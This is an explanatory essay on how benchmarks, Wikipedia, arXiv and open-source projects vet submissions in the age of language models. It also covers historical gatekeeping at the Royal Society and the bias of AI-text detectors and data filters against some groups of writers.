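A developer who has the training data can search it directly for test questions, usually by breaking each question into short runs of consecutive words and looking for documents that contain many of the same runs. In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) did this for 159.6 million science documents that a language model had written for training smaller models. They counted a document as contaminated if it shared at least 40% of a test passage, or at least 60% of an answer along with some meaningful terms. They confirmed 17 contaminated documents, or about one in nine million. The same check found 313 among the 39.1 million documents in Cosmopedia-v2, an older synthetic collection, or one in 125,000.

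The search also matched 190 documents to a reading test called SQuAD, but the researchers read them and found that all were false alarms. False alarms outnumbered confirmed cases by eleven to one. Reading every match is manageable with 207 documents but would not be with 200,000.

The check that Vitabile and colleagues used, like the one on *MedPRMBench*, could miss reworded questions, so their conclusion that all their benchmark scores are trustworthy is too strong. For example, "A train travels 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its average speed?" can be reworded as "How fast is a train going if it covers 60 km in three-quarters of an hour?" Of the eleven three-word runs in the first version, only "60 km in" appears in the second, so the overlap is 9%, yet a model trained on either version would have seen the problem. Rewording is especially worrying in synthetic data, because the model that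 wrote the documents may have learned test questions during its own training and passed them on in different words.

### Secret tests and public ones

The simplest protection against leakage is to keep the test private. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight in its index to tests with private questions or answers. One is FrontierCode 2.0, in which the software company Cognition judges whether the people who run a project would accept a model's code change.

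But keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because anyone could download it. Nobody outside Cognition can do the same for FrontierCode, so everyone else has to trust that Cognition's checks are better than those behind SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers reviewed each task and still missed faults. Hobbes made much the same complaint about experiments done behind closed doors. Almost every hard public test that has been thoroughly audited has turned out to have faults, so private tests probably have some too.

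Several test makers publish part of a test and keep the rest private. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) released about 20% of its 544 prompts. Artificial Analysis publishes a subset of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and has adjusted that subset so that models score about the same on the public and private parts. If a later model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen those questions. Small leaks would be hard to detect this way, because a model that should get 80% on a sample of 110 questions will often score four points higher or lower by luck.

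A public sample is more useful for finding wrong answers. If outsiders checked 110 randomly chosen questions and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the answers in the whole test were wrong. But the test's owner currently picks the sample, so outsiders can't be sure it is random. An owner could remove this doubt at no cost by letting outsiders randomly draw the questions to be released.

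Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set of questions, partly to check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. It promises a version called HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new questions. Replacing questions limits the damage from leaks, but each new question needs vetting, and few experts can do it.

### Who can check a question that few people can answer?

Kelly and colleagues' questions were much easier to vet. They ask for things like how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, so almost anyone can check the answers. The five best models got 96 to 98% right, which would be very unlikely if many of the recorded answers were wrong.

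There may be only a handful of suitable reviewers in the world for the hummingbird question. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments so that models cannot find the answers online, but this means reviewers cannot look them up either. When only the contributor has seen the result, a reviewer with a PhD in a neighbouring subject can judge whether the answer is plausible but not whether it is true. The organisers could ask for the laboratory record or photographs. They could also reasonably leave out any question that no second person can confirm, though the test would then cover less of what specialists know.

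The problem is smaller when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. A reviewer who cannot solve an equation can still substitute the answer and see whether it works. Test makers could favour such questions, though these are much more common in mathematics than in medicine or history.

AI models are increasingly doing some of the vetting. OpenAI found that flaws have recently become easier to detect because agents can run the code and read every failed attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents were more cautious than the engineers and missed some faults, but "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a task the agents had flagged. Models can also help find suspicious answers in subjects with few experts. If a model answers a question several times and disagrees with the answer key each time, the key may be wrong.

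Letting models make the final decision would be a mistake. Models from different companies share many of their errors, as Kohli's panel showed, so their agreement against a recorded answer is only a reason for a person to check it again. Some of the disputed answers will be wrong, but others will be right and belong to questions on which all the leading models make the same mistake. A test maker who deleted every disputed question would lose those valid questions too, and the models' scores would go up.

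## How do open communities cope when submissions outrun reviewers?

The makers of a test can stop collecting questions once they have more than their reviewers can handle, but open communities can't easily stop submissions. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and strangers can send code to most open-source projects. For years, the effort of producing something plausible kept the number of submissions manageable. A language model can now write an article, a bug report or a scientific paper in minutes, but checking whether it is right can still take a skilled person hours.

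Reviewers could also learn something about the sender from the effort put into a submission. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan describes a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work. Using AI made applicants 51% more likely to hear back from an employer. But the link between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied weakened by 51%, presumably because anyone could now produce a well-fitted letter. Employers shifted from vetting content to vetting the source, paying more attention to applicants' past work.

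Wikipedia's editors have lost a similar signal. Sage Ross is the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit the encyclopedia. In its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross explains that editors used to judge newcomers by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject. Somebody who wants to promote a company can now use a chatbot to produce any amount of neutral-sounding text that passes both tests.

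### How a backlog forms

Suppose ten volunteers each give a project five hours a week and a review takes an hour on average, so together they can handle 50 submissions a week. If submissions arrive at random and review times vary a lot, the average number waiting or under review is roughly

a ÷ (c − a),

where a is the number of submissions that arrive each week and c is the number the volunteers can handle.

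| Submissions a week | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | Less than a day |
| 45 | 9 | A day and a half |
| 49 | 49 | A week |
| 60 | Grows by 10 every week | About 10 weeks after a year, and still rising |

Delays grow quickly even before submissions reach the volunteers' limit of 50 a week, because at 49 the volunteers have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Above 50, the backlog keeps growing. After a year at 60 a week, 520 submissions are waiting. If submissions then drop to 45 a week, the backlog shrinks by only five a week and takes two years to clear. The volunteers would probably quit or read less carefully long before then.

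Skilled reviewers are hard to find and slow to train, so most communities have tried to reduce the number of submissions or the time each one takes to review.

### Claims that the sources don't support

Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so the encyclopedia can't rely much on their credentials. It relies instead on a rule called verifiability, which requires that readers be able to check a claim against a published source that supports it. Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026) explains that editors don't have to establish that the claim is true. Someone who knows little about beetles can therefore check a sentence about beetles if they can get the source and read it.

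Early chatbots often invented references, which an editor could expose with a quick search. Newer models can search the web, so they usually cite real sources but often get their contents wrong. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), describes a machine-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited German and French works that were real but off the subject, and the French one was about a different creature. Somebody had to open both works to discover this.

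Reviewing 178 suspect articles took about half of Wiki Education's staff a month, according to the organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Wiki Education, which by its own account brings in about 19% of all new active editors on the English Wikipedia, had run the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged those 178. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that did not include the information.

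People misreport sources too, so this figure would be more informative next to the rate for unflagged articles. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who sets Wikipedia assignments, told a Wiki Education panel that he can always find an unsupported claim in his students' flagged text, but he presumably looks harder at that text than at unflagged text.

Wiki Education is now trying to turn newcomers into checkers. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes an exercise in which participants take an article containing text that Pangram has flagged, read the source and try to find the claim in it.

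A volunteer group called WikiProject AI Cleanup does similar work across the encyclopedia. It began in December 2023, after several editors noticed that odd articles kept using the same phrases, such as "stands as a testament". Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder and doctoral student in artificial intelligence, described its methods in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the interview, the clues have shifted from stock phrases to subtler habits of sentence structure. One such habit proves nothing, but the evidence gets stronger as more appear. Volunteers also look for unlikely behaviour, such as someone posting five articles of several thousand words in five minutes.

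When the volunteers find a suspicious passage, they check its sources, look at what else the same person has added, and usually ask that person about it. 林 notes that even a very high detector score is not a valid reason to delete an article quickly, because people sometimes write the way models do.

Deleting a Wikipedia article can involve a week-long discussion, which is fair to contributors but slow. In August 2025 the editors therefore sped up the easiest decisions. An administrator can now delete an article immediately if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user. A comment in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that generating bogus content quickly is "problematic if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

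### The ban on model-written text

On 20 March 2026 the editors of the English Wikipedia went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 44 to 2 according to Notabilias and 40 to 2 according to Quartz, which may have used an earlier count. The previous guideline had covered only new articles generated from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The new policy's stated reason for the ban is that model-written text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies" (quoted in 404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

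Lebleu, who proposed the ban, also worried about AI agents that can edit around the clock with no person involved. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages.

There are two exceptions. Editors can ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They need to be careful, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the source no longer supports it, according to a passage of the policy reproduced in The Living Library. Editors can also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result.

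Translation seems the riskier exception. 404 Media reported that an organisation called OKA had contractors paste articles into popular chatbots to translate them. OKA told them to check any changes when they used chatbots to improve articles, but invented details still reached Wikipedia.

The German edition had passed a stricter ban in February, by a much closer vote of 208 to 108. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and includes text that a model has only edited, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Administrators can permanently block people who repeatedly break it.

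Editors still can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a sentence. The English guideline tells them not to act on style alone, but to consider the contributor's record and whether the text meets the content rules. Someone who uses a model and carefully checks every citation will therefore probably get away with it. The ban may help mainly by letting editors remove a bad machine-written article without arguing over each sentence.

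### Did the ban reduce machine-made articles?

Lebleu worked with the makers of Pangram, an AI detector, to estimate what share of new Wikipedia articles and drafts is machine-made. Pangram flagged about 20% in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated about 5% for new articles in August 2024, but it used other detectors and did not count drafts.

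Le Fil IA reports that it is too early to tell whether the ban caused the recent fall. The ban began on 20 March, so people probably wrote many of the early 2026 articles before it. Text from newer models may also be harder to detect. If the true share stayed at 20% and Pangram went from catching every machine-made article to catching 78% of them, the flagged share would fall from 20% to 15.6%. Such a large drop in Pangram's detection rate would be surprising for unedited text, since Desai and colleagues found that a recent version caught 97% of it, but many people edit what a chatbot gives them.

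Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release, so its figures are probably a minimum. A better test of the ban would be to run one up-to-date detector on all articles and drafts from both periods, including deleted ones, and see whether the share flagged drops after 20 March.

Machine-made text can also get into Wikipedia through its sources. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites largely generated by AI. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Such a reference can pass the verifiability check because the source does contain the claim, even if nobody checked whether the claim was true. Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, announced that Wikimédia France, a charity that supports Wikipedia, is working with Next on a moderation tool aimed at these sites. Vetting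 sources seems useful here, because judging 2,187 sites takes much less effort than judging 30,000 references.

### Vouching for newcomers

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv before peer review. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, the first time it had received that many in a month. That is about double the monthly level of 2020, or growth of about 12% a year, compared with 2% at the Royal Society between 1865 and 1935. AI can't explain all of this growth, because arXiv was already growing quickly.

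Until January 2026, an email address from a recognised university or institute was usually enough for a first-time author to post a paper on arXiv. Since 21 January, most newcomers have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. In mathematics, people with an institutional address may not need an endorsement if they have already co-authored an arXiv paper, according to *Math Endorsement*. The same page describes endorsement as a method that "can scale with arXiv's growth" for verifying that contributors belong to the scientific community.

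Endorsement resembles the Royal Society's communication rule, except that an endorser vouches for a person rather than for each paper. After one endorsement, an author can keep posting in the same field, so the check takes little work, but it doesn't stop careless papers from established authors. Submissions passed 30,000 only two months after the change, so endorsement has not stopped the growth, though the number might have risen faster without it.

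Open-source programmers have a similar system called Vouch, which Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released in February 2026. A project that uses it keeps a list of people whom a trusted member has vouched for, and can automatically turn away code from anyone else. Members can also denounce people, and projects can rely on one another's lists.

Sharing lists saves each project from judging the same person again, but it also spreads mistakes. If one project vouches for a false identity, every project that relies on its list may let that identity in. An attacker can also earn a place on a list with a few good contributions, a weakness Yu and colleagues pointed out in judging accounts by their past behaviour. Vouch should work best against strangers who send machine-written code to a project they have never contacted, but it can't detect when a trusted member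 starts doing the same.

### Penalties, fees and rewards

A community can also discourage bad submissions. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output (404 Media). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

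Careful authors are unlikely to leave such comments in a paper, so the high standard of evidence should keep wrongful bans rare. It also lets anyone avoid a ban by deleting the comments and looking up the references. But if the threat of a ban persuades authors to look up their references, they take over some of the checking from readers.

Curl, an open-source program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them machine-written. He wrote that fewer than one in twenty of the reports its volunteers read in 2025 had described a real flaw.

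Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a chatbot's report has a 2% chance of being right. Sending it takes a few minutes and earns $10 on average, but it costs somebody else an hour. Ending the bounty removes that incentive, but it also stops paying the careful researcher whose report has a 50% chance of being right. A refundable deposit of $15, which a sender loses if the report is wrong, would be a milder remedy. The chatbot's user would then lose money on average,

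0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $15 = −$4.70,

while the careful researcher could still expect to gain about $242. A deposit would also put off some honest people who can't easily pay, but so would removing the reward for those who depend on it.

### Examining authors on their own papers

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether authors understand what they submit. The name combines the GRE, a university admissions exam, with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. An author uploads a paper and lists their contributions, and a language model writes questions about those contributions. The author answers under supervision, which makes it harder to ask a chatbot for help.

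Authors have to answer four kinds of question. They pick the version of a claim that matches the paper, explain a decision the paper doesn't justify, explain a concept it uses without explaining, and describe a realistic situation in which its method or main finding would break down. One question was why a survey had presented some scenarios in a fixed order instead of shuffling them all.

In the first trial, 31 researchers each took two 15-minute exams of eight questions, one on a paper of their own and one on a paper they did not know. The scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90. If one exam of each kind were picked at random, the one on the researcher's own paper would have the higher score 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

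An AUC summarises results across every possible pass mark, so an editor can't use it to work out how many genuine authors would fail. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a pass mark that failed 5% of genuine authors would fail about 57% of everyone else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers come from people who don't understand them. The exam would fail 57 of them and 45 of the 900 genuine authors, so 44% of those who failed would be genuine. Payan and colleagues accept that a fail by itself should not count as proof that an author broke the rules.

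The trial was also easier than the real task, because the participants had no reason to study the unfamiliar paper in advance. Someone who submits a chatbot's paper and expects an exam can prepare for it. Payan and colleagues would regard some of this preparation as a benefit, because an author who has studied the paper can better find its mistakes. Mass production would also become less attractive, because somebody who submitted 100 papers a year would spend 25 hours in exams, plus the time needed to learn what the papers said.

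An expert who didn't work on a paper might also pass. The trial found no significant difference between unfamiliar papers inside and outside the participants' own fields, but with 31 people it could easily have missed a difference. Passing also doesn't show that the author checked anything, and a knowledgeable author can still invent data.

The model that wrote and graded the questions needs checking too. Participants said it should accept different but equally correct answers. Some began to doubt their own expertise when the system disagreed with them, which is worrying in an exam meant to measure whether people can judge a model's work. Most still supported using such exams but disagreed about whether a low score should lead to automatic rejection or only to a closer look.

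### Using software for the first check

Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia has warned people when they paste text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data, and the other language editions followed in October. The warning may stop people who don't know the rules, but anyone determined can retype the text. A member of AI Cleanup has also built a tool that uses a model to compare a page's references with the claims they are supposed to support. The tool makes mistakes, but Le Fil IA describes it as useful for weeding out obvious cases on a large scale.

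Modest screening can make a large difference when reviewers are only slightly overloaded. If the volunteers in the earlier example receive 60 submissions a week and software correctly sends back 15 for making unsupported claims, they have 45 left to read and can keep up again. They would still need to check some of the rejected submissions to find out how often the software makes mistakes.

Chatbot providers could also reduce submissions at the source. Claude sometimes declines to write a Wikipedia article because of the encyclopedia's rules. If every major provider's chatbot did the same, it would discourage casual users, but others could modify a downloadable model to get around the restriction.

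Proof assistants can give mathematicians more help than most reviewers get from software, but even when a machine has checked a proof, somebody has to read the statement, relate it to earlier work and decide whether it matters. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) notes that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. At a day each, 300 results would take one mathematician more than a working year.

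### Closing the queue

Correct submissions can overwhelm a reviewer as easily as wrong ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid readers small rewards for finding mistakes in his books, including *The Art of Computer Programming*. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a report that he had temporarily stopped accepting submissions because readers with language models could produce them faster than he could check them. Its headline suggests that many of the reported mistakes were real. If so, detecting and rejecting machine-written submissions would have helped Knuth little, because he would have lost corrections he wanted.

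A pause immediately stops the queue from growing and takes no work to run. It suits one author better than an encyclopedia, which needs daily corrections and whose supply of new editors has already declined. A pause also doesn't get rid of the reports, since readers can save theirs until Knuth accepts them again. He could then limit each reader to, say, five reports a month. Readers would have to decide which mistakes mattered most and make sure they were real, so more of the checking would fall to the people with the models.

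## Whom does gatekeeping exclude, and when does exclusion cost accuracy?

Endorsements, deposits, exams and closed queues exclude some people whose work is sound. Such work may go unnoticed for decades, as John Waterston's paper on gases did. Excluding these people is unfair to them, but the community loses knowledge only if nobody else supplies what they would have contributed. Robert Boyle's treatment of divers illustrates the difference. He dismissed their testimony on one subject about a year after basing much of a tract on what divers had told him.

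### Ignorant divers and useful ones

In 1672 Boyle defended his results on water pressure against Henry More, who objected that divers felt no crushing pressure. Boyle had wrapped a bladder round the mouth of a vial of mercury, stood the vial in water and seen the bladder change shape. Glass vessels also broke under water when he emptied them of air. In a passage that Shapin and Schaffer quote, Boyle replied that effects on lifeless objects should count for more than the "suspicious, and sometimes disagreeing accounts of ignorant divers". He thought prejudice could affect even the bodily sensations of "vulgar men".

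Boyle was right that water exerts pressure, but the divers were probably also right that they barely felt it. Water presses on a diver from every side and the fluids in the body press back, so at a modest depth a person feels little except in the ears and other air-filled spaces. Boyle could have accepted the divers' report and rejected only what More inferred from it.

A year earlier, Boyle had published a tract on the temperature of the sea, excerpted in Linguistic DNA's *Selected quad for the lemma*. He wrote that he "never pretended to be a Diver" but had questioned people who were. One had gone to the bottom in a diving bell and found the air very cold until his breath and body warmed it. A ship's commander told Boyle that he cooled his wine off Africa by hanging the bottles 20 or 30 fathoms down overnight. A traveller had felt a lead weight raised from 400 fathoms and thought ice could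 not have chilled his hands more. Boyle correctly concluded that the sea is generally colder further down, although many people then believed the opposite. When he heard that divers near Ceylon had found the bottom warmer than the top, he looked for local causes and did not call the divers ignorant.

Boyle had done his own experiments on pressure, so he lost little by ignoring what divers said about it. But he could not measure the temperature of the sea bed, and if he had trusted only gentlemen, he would have had very little to write about. He may also have found it easier to believe divers who did not contradict him.

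### The people who worked the pump

Boyle's paid technicians did not count as witnesses, although they often knew the equipment best. *The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) drew attention to how seldom technicians appear in the history of science. *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016) notes that when employers did mention them, it was usually to explain a mistake or an accident. According to *modest witnesses*, technicians appear in Boyle's writings as the unnamed people responsible for exploding pumps and impure materials.

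Excluding technicians may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Boyle's dispute with Huygens was about whose pump leaked, and the person who cranked a pump every day was well placed to know. Boyle reported many leaks, so some of what his technicians knew must have reached his readers, but only when he thought it worth including. Nobody can now tell how much he left out. An exceptional technician could still be admitted, as Robert Hooke was when he rose from Boyle's paid assistant to Fellow of the Royal Society.

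### Good enough for a medal

The Royal Society's exclusion of women is a clearer case, because the Society had already judged and approved some of their work. Hertha Ayrton was an authority on the electric arc, the bright discharge used in early lamps. The engineer John Perry presented her paper on it to the Society in 1901 and nominated her for the fellowship in January 1902, with the signatures of nine Fellows who knew her. The Royal Society's *Almost a fellow* (2012) reports that the Council then consulted a lawyer, who advised that married women were not eligible, and that an unmarried woman, if elected, would lose her place by marrying. He suggested applying for a supplemental charter if the Society wanted to admit women. Instead, the Society had his opinion printed and sent to all the Fellows. Four years later it gave Ayrton its Hughes Medal for her research.

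A 1919 law removed the legal obstacle to electing women, and the Council accepted this in 1922, but the Society elected none until 1945. Moore (2025), in *Great barriers*, describes how the Fellows' dining club invited the two Bakerian lecturers of 1923, G. I. Taylor and C. F. Elam, without realising that Constance Elam was a woman. Elam, a metallurgist, tactfully wrote that the invitation was based on a misunderstanding, and the relieved members sent her chocolates. Although her experiments had passed the Society's content vetting, as a woman she could not dine with the people who had vetted them.

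In 1943 the Royal Society's leaders began a campaign to nominate women, and a large majority of Fellows voted to admit them, according to Physics Today's *The Royal Society's first woman physicist*. The first two women elected were the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale and the biochemist Marjory Stephenson. Over four years the Society elected eight women and 88 men, according to its *Pioneering women* (2023).

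The Society still received some results from women, who could publish through a Fellow, but it lost much of their judgement because nearly all its referees were Fellows. In 1938 the naturalist John Stanley Gardiner asked the Society's president about electing women and suggested the zoologist Sidnie Manton. She became a Fellow ten years later, and in the meantime some papers on her subject probably went to overworked referees who knew less about it.

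### The modest witness and the discredited one

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway thought exclusion was part of how experimental science established its authority. Her "modest witness" is the kind of observer Boyle's reports called for, a man so self-effacing that the facts seem to come straight from nature. In a passage quoted by The Victorian Web (2000), Haraway points out that women were excluded because they lacked the independent status a witness needed, not because of their intelligence. Boyle treated his aristocratic sisters as equals in difficult religious discussions.

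Haraway (2004), in *Modest_Witness@Second_Millenium*, recounts a demonstration of the air pump at which high-born women made the experimenters let the air back in to save a suffocating bird. The men later repeated the procedure at night to avoid such interruptions. This excluded some witnesses and their objection, but it did not make the result wrong, because a bird without air dies regardless of who is present. Haraway's account is more useful for understanding whose word counted than for judging whether the experiments were reliable, and she called it "ridiculous" to treat Boyle's example as the whole story of modern science.

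Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, deals more directly with lost knowledge. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a hearer believe her less than he should. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father replies that there is female intuition, "and then there are facts". She is right, so he wrongs her and misses the truth about his son. Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to make quick judgements, and that some are sound, such as that kidney specialists can be trusted about kidneys. Source vetting would be impossible without such stereotypes.

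Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice, which makes it hard to apply to software. In *Replies to critics* (2008), she maintains that an innocent mistake about someone's credibility doesn't count. Perrine disagrees in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, and suggests that people can suffer this kind of harm without any prejudice. Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”* (2012) explains that Anderson distinguished wrongs that one person does to another from wrongs that arise in institutions. Fricker has since discussed this as an expansion of her idea, according to the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*. Anderson's version fits data filters better, because a filter can remove a group's writing, and with it knowledge that matters for accuracy, even if nobody involved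 dislikes the group.

Luzzi discusses other critics who argue that giving some people too much credibility can also be unjust, for example when it leaves another group with too little. The Royal Society gave Ernest Rutherford's students extra credibility when it printed their papers without a referee's review. Any project that accepts work from known contributors without checking it runs the same risk.

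### What does refusing strangers cost?

Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions. Known contributors send 700, of which 35 (5%) are bad, and unknown contributors send 300, of which 65 (22%) are bad. An item from an unknown contributor is therefore about four times as likely to be bad. The project could admit everything, refuse all unknown contributors, or have someone review each item from an unknown contributor. Suppose the reviewer would catch 80% of the bad items and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones.

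| Policy | Sound items kept | Bad items kept | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuse unknown contributors | 665 | 35 | 5% |
| Review unknown contributors' items | 888 | 48 | 5.1% |

Refusing strangers halves the share of bad items but also excludes 235 sound ones, or 26% of all sound items. That is 3.6 sound items lost for every bad one kept out, so refusing strangers is worthwhile only if a bad item does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A document that helps plant a hidden behaviour in a model might well do that much harm, but an ordinary false sentence in pretraining text probably doesn't.

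Reviewing the strangers' items leaves almost the same share of bad items and loses only 12 sound ones, but it takes 300 reviews. Spending those reviews on known contributors' items instead would catch about 12 bad items rather than 52. Knowing who sent an item therefore helps the project decide what to review first, even if it refuses nobody.

The bad share also doesn't show which subjects the items cover. Suppose each item answers one question, and a system looks up the answers to all 1,000 questions. If the project admits everything, the system gets 90% right. If the project refuses strangers and its known contributors can cover the same subjects just as well, the system gets 95% right. But if nobody else covers the strangers' 300 subjects, the system has to guess on those questions. With four options each, it gets about 75 of them right, plus 665 of the other 700, for a total of 74%, even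 though the bad share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

If u is the share of questions on subjects that only strangers cover, then

accuracy after refusing strangers = 0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.25 × u.

Accuracy falls below the original 90% once u exceeds about 7%. A real model could often infer some of the missing answers from related subjects. If it got 60% of the uncovered questions right, refusing strangers would lower accuracy only once u exceeded about 14%.

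The project could easily miss the loss. If it draws its test questions from the items it accepted, the test won't cover the missing subjects, and the system will still score 95%.

### Newcomers who did not come back

Wikipedia has faced a similar trade-off. The English edition had more than 51,000 active editors in 2007 and about 31,000 by the summer of 2013, according to Tom Simonite's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013). In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) tested whether newcomers had become worse by having people read the first edits of a sample from different years and judge whether each newcomer was acting in good faith. The share who were had changed little since 2006. But other editors were undoing more of these good-faith newcomers' work, increasingly with software built to fight vandalism, and newcomers whose work had been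 undone were less likely to stay.

The study did not assign people to groups at random, so those whose edits were undone may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the parts of the analysis they could on hundreds of other wikis and found similar patterns, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Wikipedia. Their study also lacked random assignment, however.

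Hill and Shaw's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) provides stronger evidence. It studied 136 wikis that had suddenly started requiring people to log in before editing, and compared activity just before and after the change. The requirement kept out much of the low-quality editing, but most of the edits it deterred were good. Even a small barrier can therefore keep out more good work than bad, because most of the people it deters meant no harm.

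Even so, the anti-vandalism software is valuable. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that when one of Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism programs was out of action, editors still removed the damage but took about twice as long. Software can also make the checking fairer. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied a system that uses a model's predictions to mark suspicious edits. Marking an edit raised its chance of removal most when the editor was established, because reviewers had tended to overlook established editors' mistakes. Without the marks, reviewers had relied more on whether somebody had an account or a profile page.

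### Whose writing looks wrong?

Detectors of machine-made text can exclude honest people because of how they write. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-made, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made very few mistakes with the American essays.

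This is probably because many detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' word choice, the detectors cleared more of the essays, and the average rate fell to about 12%.

The study used only 91 essays and compared them with American schoolchildren's writing, so it cannot give a reliable rate for non-native writers in general. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained their own detectors on essays from the GRE, the graduate admissions exam, and found no bias against non-native speakers. The opposite results are compatible because these detectors were trained on the same kind of writing they were tested on. The best commercial detectors have also improved a great deal since 2023, and Desai and colleagues found almost no false positives in their English documents.

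A detector with a low average false-positive rate can still have a high rate for one group of writers. If it wrongly flags 1% of human documents, and all of those come from a group that wrote 10% of the documents, it flags 10% of that group's work. Anyone who uses a detector to clean a collection needs its false-positive rate for each group of writers the collection is meant to represent.

Filters that select pretraining text for "quality" raise the same problem on a larger scale. Developers commonly train a classifier to recognise text that resembles a reference set, such as Wikipedia and books, then discard web pages that score badly. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter described for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from schools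 in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably score factual news sources above unreliable ones, or prize-winning books above others. The filter measured how closely a page resembled the reference texts, which is only loosely related to whether the page is accurate.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten filters to 10.3 million web pages on which people or organisations describe themselves, and compared whose pages remained. Some quality filters behaved more like subject-matter filters, and tools meant to keep only English pages missed English from some parts of the world.

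A blunter method is to delete pages that contain words on a blocklist. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the blocklist used for C4, a large web collection. It removed 42% of documents whose language resembled African American English and 32% of those that resembled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those closest to White American English. A statistical model of dialect assigned these categories, so they are approximate, but the difference is too large to dismiss. These studies measured what the filters removed and did not compare models trained with and without that text, so any effect on accuracy is inferred. The loss should matter most for dialects and regions that have little text to begin with.

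### When the minority is right

A project can admit people and still exclude what they know by taking a majority vote on every item. Suppose only a fifth of annotators, all from one group, recognise a certain phrase as an insult. If five annotators chosen at random judge the phrase, members of the group will form a majority only about 6% of the time, and otherwise the recorded label will be "harmless". Methods that estimate annotators' reliability from how often they agree with others could then give members of this group even less weight.

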